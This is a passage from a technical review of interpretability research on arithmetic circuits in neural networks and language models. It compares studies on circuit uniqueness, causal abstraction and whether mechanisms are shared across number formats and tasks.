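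Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss, so the algorithm is slightly better at addition than the network. The network has small extra terms that raise its loss slightly, and the algorithm omits them. These terms hardly matter here, because the loss was already close to zero. In a language model that gets many sums wrong, the omitted terms might cause the errors.

### The same task with a different algorithm

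*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a similar network can solve the same problem in another way. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had normal attention, and others had constant attention, which couldn't depend on the numbers. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. The transformers with normal attention then added the angles as Nanda and colleagues describe, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm.

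The network with constant attention used an algorithm called Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 0 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all give 1, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the midpoint's line gives the answer. The network can find this line using absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily, instead of the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs.

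For one circle with frequency *w*, the two algorithms give candidate *c* these logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza's logits depend on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. On the clock face, the right answer's logit is always 1 under the Clock, but under the Pizza it is 0.97 for 0 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3, and 0 for 1 + 7. The last is 0 because 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three.

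With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a fairly good fit. The dependence on *a* − *b* is better evidence, because the Clock formula does not predict it.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed normal and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with more normal attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with less tended to learn the Pizza, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others also added perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues left the question of how they did so for future work.

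*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are not fundamentally different, because both turn two angles into the angle of their sum and differ only in the intermediate representations. The disagreement is about how detailed a description must be to count as an algorithm. The two networks share a method if the description includes only the circles and the final angle, but not if it also includes the steps between them. The differences in those steps lead to different predictions about which sums will be hardest.

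### Reusing an addition module

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested whether a network uses the same mechanism when it first has to look up the numbers. Their two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, adds modulo 59 on prompts such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19". Either number in the sum may be a variable. During training, they left out about 30% of the number pairs in every form, and never used certain variables in the first or second place of the sum. The trained network answered more than 99% of prompts correctly on both kinds of new prompt.

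In one proposed algorithm, the attention layers find the two numbers and the last MLP adds them. To test the addition step, researchers computed what the second attention layer would write for each number, added the two vectors, and passed the sum directly through the MLP to the output. This isolated path gave the right answer for 99.94% of all number pairs. The MLP's neurons also had the wave patterns expected from Nanda and colleagues' work.

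The input to the MLP is almost identical for "b+19" with *b* = 17 and for plain "17+19". Since the MLP has no other input, variables very likely use the same path as plain numbers. Swapping these input vectors between the two prompts would be a more direct test, because even a small difference between them can affect later neurons. Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run in detail, though they expect other runs to give similar results.

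### The objection that any algorithm fits

The alignments above use fixed locations or straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function.

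There are five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so the network never loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

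The three-number example shows why this is enough. If the activation at *L* identifies the whole prompt, an unrestricted map can recover *a*, *b* and *c* from it, add *a* and *b*, and use the result as the variable *S*. After a swap, the map can produce whatever activation makes the rest of the network output 12, so the test succeeds even though the map did the addition.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using small invertible neural networks. One experiment used Pythia language models and the indirect object identification (IOI) task, with an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. A flexible map reached near-perfect IIA even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, flexible maps reached more than 80% in a random network. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables had been harder to swap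 in the last layer, but this pattern disappeared with flexible maps. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results from models with random weights.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. In the IOI experiment, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled reason to assume that a network stores everything linearly, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss variables the network really uses, while a flexible one may find variables that aren't there. A linear swap would still work on the helix account, which they list among the evidence for non-linear storage, because the helix's nine values lie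 along fixed directions and swapping all nine would replace the number.

Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, since the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from a sample. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. This test is informative but not decisive, because the same kind of map did generalise to new prompts with familiar names. A comparable test for arithmetic would keep some operands out of training entirely. Running the same search on a randomly initialised model would also show how much of the score the map can produce on its own.

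### Tests on sums in a large model

Feucht and colleagues ran interchange interventions on Llama 3.1 8B, using plain additions and questions such as "What is six months after August?". They used distributed alignment search with at most 16 directions, trained separately for each task. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, accuracy for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the result began to work. Plain additions followed the same pattern, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs.

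A model could reach the answer February by moving around a circle of 12 months, or by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into a month. To test which algorithm the model uses, the researchers swapped activations between tasks. If the model uses ordinary addition, inserting the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make it answer February. These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

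In the other direction, inserting the result from "six months after August" into an addition should give 14. This worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers of 114 as successes. The swaps never made the model answer with a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also led to different numbers, which a circle of 12 can't explain. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the swap gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of these errors seem to arise in the conversion to a month.

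These results hold up fairly well against Sutter and colleagues' objection because the maps are linear and nobody trained them on swaps between tasks. But the results show only that the model computes a sum, not how. They would be the same whether the MLP used heuristics, rotation or a group of neurons for each digit.

For plain addition, even a perfect score for the sum would mean little, because the sum is the answer and the claim that some directions hold it is the trivial model. A test of the method needs a variable other than the answer, such as a single digit or a carry. The digit swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* are interchange interventions of this kind. In Llama 3 8B, they worked only some of the time for single digits and mostly failed for a carry.

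## Whether a task has one circuit or many

The phrase "the subtraction circuit" implies that a model has only one. Search methods encourage this assumption because they usually return a single subgraph. A faithfulness test checks whether that subgraph works, but not whether a very different one would work as well.

### When two circuits tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of the interchangeable parts that Wang and colleagues' completeness test is meant to detect. The input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If only one part is set to 0, the output still equals X, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful.

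Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that can each do the task alone and can be swapped without changing the network. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B}, the only complete description, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Other general preferences can't break the tie, because any score that doesn't depend on the components' names must be the same for both circuits.

Intervening on one part at a time does help. The table shows the outputs for X = 0 and X = 1 when we force A or B to be 1.

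| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| {A} | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| {B} | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| {A, B} | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The circuit {A} fails in the last column because it leaves B out, so changing B has no effect on it. Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of circuits that match exactly. The interventions to try are obvious here, but in a model with half a million edges nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the candidate circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the circuits that fit the evidence instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

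In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several circuits reproduced a network's output without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their variables. Each algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 in more than one place.

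Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or locations. The incompatible explanations are therefore not just descriptions at different levels of detail. But XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail, so explanations of a language model may not be equally ambiguous.

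### How little two circuits can share

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method learns a mask for each edge, as edge pruning does, but sets ablated edges to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On indirect object identification (IOI), this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both of which ranked the right name higher on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1% (shared edges divided by all edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits). For tasks on grammar and Python docstrings, they found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies above 91%.

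The two IOI circuits share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected for two random sets of the same sizes, though the researchers describe these overlaps as close to chance. The circuits also don't seem to be independent. When the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the model scored the right name above the wrong one only 46% of the time, even though it still included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit depends on some of the shared edges, or the other remaining edges interfere with it.

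The overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues used edge pruning to find circuits that only had to choose the right name, some pairs overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, every pair overlapped by at least 34%. This fits the A-or-B example, in which stricter tests leave fewer candidates.

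Circuit searches can find different circuits for the same task even when they aren't designed to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied ACDC to five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as they continued a repeated sequence of unrelated words. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, or from a mixture of all four. The search was run three times for each of these five conditions, with new words each time. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions overlapped by 37% on average, and circuits from the same condition overlapped by only 38.5%, so word frequency explains very little of the difference between circuits.

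*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the choices a researcher makes when searching for a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small: the search objective, ablation, counterfactuals, metric, size threshold, prompts and random sample. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

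Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit with 10 edges can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one that has 10,000, and such pairs make up 18% of the total. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The choice of method still matters, but much less than the overall figure suggests.

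### Whether different edges do different work

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, adding the edges that appeared in only one, and measuring how much accuracy rose in every condition. The added edges raised accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. The paper concludes that the circuits differ in structure but not in what they compute.

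They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on prompts whose first token determined the rule, which was to copy a token from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, while circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 79%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although two mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

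Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. They swapped the residual stream between prompts from different frequency bands and got the predicted answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But they replaced the whole stream at the last position, in a late layer where the stream probably already held the answer. In that case, the swap would succeed whether or not the model had reached the two answers in the same way.

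Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale compared which prompts each pair of circuits answered correctly and found that the circuits agreed on 60% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree as often as chance would predict from their accuracies and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.015. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right therefore barely helps predict which ones another will.

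The two studies tested different kinds of circuit:

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Continuing a repeated sequence | IOI |
| What varied | Words in the prompts | Search method, ablation, metric, size and prompts |
| Circuit accuracy | 88% to 96% in the four larger models | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Main test | Do one condition's edges help in the others? | Are two circuits right on the same prompts? |

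An accuracy of 51% on IOI is no better than guessing between two names. Circuits with chance accuracy will not agree on individual prompts, so part of the low kappa comes from circuits that can't do the task. Changing the ablation also changes what a circuit has to do, whereas the same ablation was used for all the Pythia circuits.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, so poor circuits don't fully explain the low values. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends mainly on whether they make the same few mistakes. The Pythia study doesn't show that its circuits make the same mistakes. Pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but circuits with accuracies of 88% to 96% would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated.

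Both findings can be true because circuits can have similar average accuracy and still give different answers on individual prompts. Even their average accuracy sometimes differs. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words got 92% right on more common words, but circuits found with more common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. Average accuracy is enough to show that several circuits suffice for a task, but researchers would also need to compare the circuits' answers and mistakes prompt by prompt to show that they follow the same algorithm.

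### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 MLP neurons, small enough that all 4,096 subsets of each can be tested. One experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

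Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same on every question. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed by only 0.12 between questions. The model evidently depends on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about any particular capital. As with the constant outputs in the toy networks described earlier, zero ablation would include these neurons in a circuit and resample ablation would probably leave them out, even if the model has only one mechanism.

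A second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about who the main character is. This made the model prefer Simba, the answer to the first step. Similar replacements worked for 28 of 32 questions across three small models, while replacing random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, the replaced neurons included two non-overlapping subsets, each enough to change the answer.

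These subsets were more common when the right answer had a small lead (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a larger one (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. This pattern would be expected if the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and two groups of neurons can each reduce that lead by 4. Changing either group then changes the answer, but the model may still need both groups to answer correctly. The experiment shows several ways to change an answer. Finding two circuits that can each produce the answer would be stronger evidence for several mechanisms.

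### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found one faithful circuit for a mixture of additions and prompts about which object is in which box. They also found a circuit for each task alone, but neither worked on the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box prompts, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms. The mixed circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B, or more than 25,000, which is easily enough to include both.

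The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 7 of the 136 pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant, which is their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. None of the 7 involved arithmetic. They tested five pairs of addition variants, all in Llama 3.1 8B. In three pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant, and in two pairs only one did.

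They also tried to separate mechanisms without knowing the variants, by grouping prompts for which similar edges mattered. This worked best for the 7 pairs with the clearest differences. For the rest, including all the arithmetic pairs, the resulting circuits differed from one another no more consistently than circuits from random groups of prompts. So there is no strong evidence here that additions in this model use several separate mechanisms, but five pairs are too few to rule it out.

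Of the studies of language models in this section, only this one tested arithmetic. The others used IOI, grammar, docstrings, repeated sequences and factual questions. None of them searched for a second arithmetic circuit that overlapped little with the first. Some arithmetic components in Llama 3 8B seem stable, since Nikankin and colleagues and Mamidanna and colleagues found the same heads for fetching the two numbers. The late MLPs may allow more alternatives. If many heuristic neurons support each answer, several subsets could probably produce it.

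### A shared core

Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating a circuit they find as *the* mechanism for a task, because it is one of many that work. The edges common to most of these circuits may instead be the real mechanism, and the remaining edges may be there only because of how the search was run.

The Pythia results support the idea of a core, but its contents depend on how many searches must find an edge for it to count. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. This core also contained most of the attention heads already known to copy repeated sequences. But in the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions gave only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating a search at least three times and keeping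 the edges that most runs select.

Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that IOI has a core, although they argue against one. They ran 20 searches with the penalty on shared edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all the resulting circuits. Random circuits of this size would almost never have even one edge in common across 20 runs. The 11 edges alone ranked the right name above the wrong one more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, did so 86.7% of the time.

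The researchers argue against this core on the grounds that none of its three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It did find good circuits without them when the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names, but this split makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit no longer has to detect which name is repeated.

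A stronger reason to doubt the core is the attention head it uses, one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the logit of the name they attend to. With almost everything else set to zero, the head has no information about where to attend and probably spreads its attention evenly. It would then lower the repeated name's logit more than the other name's because the repeated name occurs twice, which would give the right answer but not in the way the full model normally does. Edges that appear in every circuit may therefore reflect the ablation that all the searches used rather than the model's own mechanism.

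Looking for shared edges can also fail when a model has alternative circuits for the same task. In the A-or-B example, {A} and {B} share nothing, so their core is empty. A majority vote would select whichever part the searches happened to return more often. The correct description is the union of the two circuits. A core is a good description only if it reproduces the behaviour by itself and changing the parts it leaves out doesn't affect the answer. None of these studies tested a core for addition or subtraction this way, so "a circuit for addition" is more accurate than "the addition circuit".

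## Whether the same circuit serves other formats and tasks

If many subgraphs can reproduce a model's answers on one set of prompts, researchers need more evidence about which parts do arithmetic, and they can get some by changing the prompt. A component that adds two and five should matter for "two plus five" as well as for "2 + 5". If it matters only for numerals, it may just be reading digits or belong to a method that the model uses only for that notation.

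This prediction applies only to the components that calculate. Other components convert the word "five" into a representation of the number 5, and these may well differ from the ones that process the token 5. A component can also matter in every format without doing arithmetic, as the first MLP probably does. A good test therefore compares the same sum in different notations, and also different tasks in the same notation.

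### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the parts they share. This is usually measured with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which divides the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts in the two circuits combined. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index is also lower when the circuits differ in size. *The Validation Gap* compares two circuits in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 53 and 245 edges, that share 49. Their Jaccard index is only 0.20, although the smaller circuit lies almost entirely inside the larger one. Dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit gives 0.92.

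Cross-task faithfulness is the usual faithfulness score, computed for a circuit found on one task and tested on another. The circuit runs on the new task's prompts, and the replacement activations come from that task's counterfactual prompts, so only the list of edges is kept from the original task.

Hanna and colleagues compared the overlap between circuits with their faithfulness on each other's tasks, using nine tasks in GPT-2 small. The two measures had a correlation of 0.86, but a moderate overlap was a poor predictor of faithfulness. The circuits for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. One reason is that the category circuit is much larger. Another is that a few edges, such as the one from the input to the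 first MLP, are often crucial, so a circuit that lacks one of them can fail despite a large overlap.

Later results support this warning. In Rai and colleagues' comparison of task variants, the median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred and 0.55 for pairs in which only one did. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found that circuits for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with one another, but they performed each other's tasks better than they performed tasks that require reasoning or factual knowledge.

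### Sums of different lengths

A circuit may not carry over fully even when the notation stays the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided additions into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each group, Sun scored the effect of ablating each of the roughly 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B. Sun then compared the edge rankings of pairs of groups using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

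Linking groups with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. Additions with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number, and swapping the lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

The number of families depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is a single family, and 80% of the families appear as the cut-off rises from 0.58 to 0.79. Ranking all edges gives much weight to edges that hardly matter, a flaw that Hanna and colleagues had pointed out in such comparisons. Because Gemma uses one token per digit, a longer number shifts all later tokens. This could change which heads fetch the digits without changing how the model adds them.

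### Numerals and number words

De Varda and colleagues compared numerals with number words on 2,000 additions and subtractions, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and showed each model one solved example in the same format. They defined the circuit for each format as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores at the last position.

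| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits share far more neurons with the numeral circuits than they would by chance. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other.

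The last column compares models with one another. Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their numeral circuit tend to do better in English. With only 13 models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.34 to 0.92, and something else about larger or better-trained models might raise both overlap and accuracy. Low overlap could also be partly a result of low accuracy, because the researchers located each circuit from the model's own answers. Most of those answers are wrong in Italian, and the neurons behind a wrong answer may not be the ones that do arithmetic.

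Comparing problems within one model avoids the differences between models. For each word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit, a total they call the loading. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The model was almost always wrong when the loading was low, and although it was right more often when the loading was high, it still failed on many of those problems.

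They also checked this result by patching. They ran each model on the sign-flipped problem, gave the numeral circuit its activations from the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved back toward its original answer. Larger shifts were associated with correct answers in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the relationship was much stronger than for random neurons.

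Measuring the model's uncertainty is a simpler way to predict mistakes. In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They also compared it with the average log probability of the model's answer and with two probes trained to predict correctness on numeral problems. Loading accounted for about as much of the variance in correctness as entropy did in English (11.0% against 11.9%), but less in Spanish (5.3% against 20.4%) and Italian (6.0% against 11.1%). It did at least as well as either probe and remained a significant predictor when all the other measures were included.

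Entropy is a better starting point for someone who only wants to predict mistakes, because it needs just one run of the model. Loading is useful because it links some of the mistakes to particular neurons, though De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what those neurons compute.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Naganna and colleagues found much more sharing. They compared symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, using only prompts that the models answered correctly. For each format, they ranked the MLP neurons in each late layer by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap was largest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell when they included more. In Llama 3 8B, the shared set for addition has 784 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the upper 16 layers.

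The researchers then tested problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. In one test, they took problems that the model solved as code or as word problems but failed in symbols, and repeated the failed runs with the shared neurons' activations from the successful runs. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% of failures when the activations came from word problems, but the results with code varied more. Replacing the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost no failures.

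Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from different activations in the same circuit, not from different circuits. The repairs show that activations from one format can produce the right answer in another, but they are weaker evidence about what went wrong. In the successful run, the shared neurons together raise the logit of the right answer, so copying their activations may just copy the answer. This would correct the output even if the original mistake came from an attention head that had fetched the wrong number.

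The experiments left all the attention heads and early layers intact, so they also don't show that the formats share those parts. Mamidanna and colleagues' three-stage arrangement failed on a word problem and a Python program, which is some reason to think the formats don't share them. All the formats could use the same late neurons but differ in how numbers reach them.

Even the shared neurons do not always respond to the same patterns. Naganna and colleagues labelled each one by the type of heuristic it matched, separately for each format. For addition, 54% of these neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the other operations, 20% to 25% did. Partial agreement was more common, and a neuron's labels in two formats had an average overlap of 0.75.

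### Why both results can be true

Naganna and colleagues call arithmetic "largely form-invariant", while de Varda and colleagues found an average overlap of only 0.145 between numerals and English words. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things.

De Varda and colleagues selected neurons from the whole network, while Naganna and colleagues looked only at late layers, and the formats may differ more in the early layers. The size of the sets also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons is about 4,600. If the model's numeral and English circuits had the average Jaccard index of 0.145, they would share about 1,160 neurons, more than the 784 in Naganna and colleagues' shared set for addition. Two circuits with a low Jaccard index can therefore still share a core large enough to produce the answer.

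The prompts also differed. De Varda and colleagues spelled out the numbers and included problems that the models got wrong. Naganna and colleagues used only problems whose answer was a single numeral token, and they took neurons only from correct runs. Two formats are more likely to use the same neurons when the model succeeds in both.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides some support for this last explanation. Its English number-word problems had three numbers, none above 50, and Llama 3.1 8B got 85.2% of them right. In de Varda and colleagues' study, the same model got at most 38% right in any of the three languages. On Kisako and colleagues' easier problems, the numeral circuit worked almost as well as the number-word circuit.

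### Arithmetic and language tasks

Kisako and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, keeping the top 2.5% of edges. Besides arithmetic in numerals and in words, the tasks included spelling out an expression without calculating it ("2 * 1 + 3" becomes "two times one plus three"), making a verb agree with its subject, and naming the category a word belongs to. The table shows cross-task faithfulness for some of these tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task the researchers tested it on.

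| Circuit | Numeral sums | Word sums | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral sums | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Word sums | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Categories | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The numeral circuit scores 0.48 on word sums, close to the 0.51 scored by the circuit found on word sums. The two circuits also overlap more than most other pairs. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the task shapes a circuit more than the notation does, and that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate.

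The circuits look less separate in the raw scores. The spelling-out task involves no arithmetic, yet its circuit scores 0.41 on numeral sums, about 70% of the arithmetic circuit's score. Unnecessary edges may account for some of this. In Qwen3 8B, the spelling-out circuit did worse on arithmetic when the researchers used the smallest circuit for each task that recovered 85% of it.

The separation from language tasks is also stronger in one direction. The numeral circuit is almost useless for naming categories, but the category circuit scores 0.34 on numeral sums, more than half the arithmetic circuit's score. The gap is much clearer in Gemma 2 2B, where the corresponding scores are 0.09 and 0.41. Scores for random edge sets of the same size would show how much of the 0.34 comes from parts that almost any circuit contains.

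In another of their tasks, the model has to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in "6 + 2 * 5". If the model worked through expressions step by step, its arithmetic circuit should be good at this. In Llama 3.1 8B, that circuit scored 0.43, but the verb agreement circuit scored 0.40, so the result is little evidence that arithmetic and this task share a step. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may calculate without first working out the order of operations, perhaps by combining heuristics.

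### Calculating a sum and checking one

A model can also have a working circuit for addition and not use it where addition would help. *The Validation Gap* tested whether four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters could spot mistakes in worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." All four calculated the sums in these prompts with 100% accuracy. But when the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the final answer ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."), their accuracy at spotting the mistake ranged from 3% to 41%.

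The circuits for checking and calculating are in different parts of the network. Checking depends mainly on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two stated numbers. The paper calls these consistency heads. The edges that matter for calculating the sum are mostly in higher layers. In three of the models, a linear probe could decode the correct sum only in those higher layers. In Phi-3-Mini, the model that scored 41%, the probe already had some success in the middle layers.

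This suggests that the models check the solution before they have computed the answer. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream from layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the probe could read the correct sum, and added it to the stream in layer 1. This raised accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81 percentage points, from about 12%. The later layers had contained the information needed to reject "5 + 8 = 16", but the heads that check the solution are in earlier layers.

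## What fine-tuning only the located heads and MLPs shows

If certain heads and MLPs do a model's arithmetic, training only those parts should be an efficient way to improve it. Several groups have tried this since 2024 and report higher scores on mathematical problems. These methods can be useful whatever the reason they work, but the gains are weak evidence about where arithmetic takes place unless training other parts of the same size would have helped less.

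### Finding the heads and knocking them out

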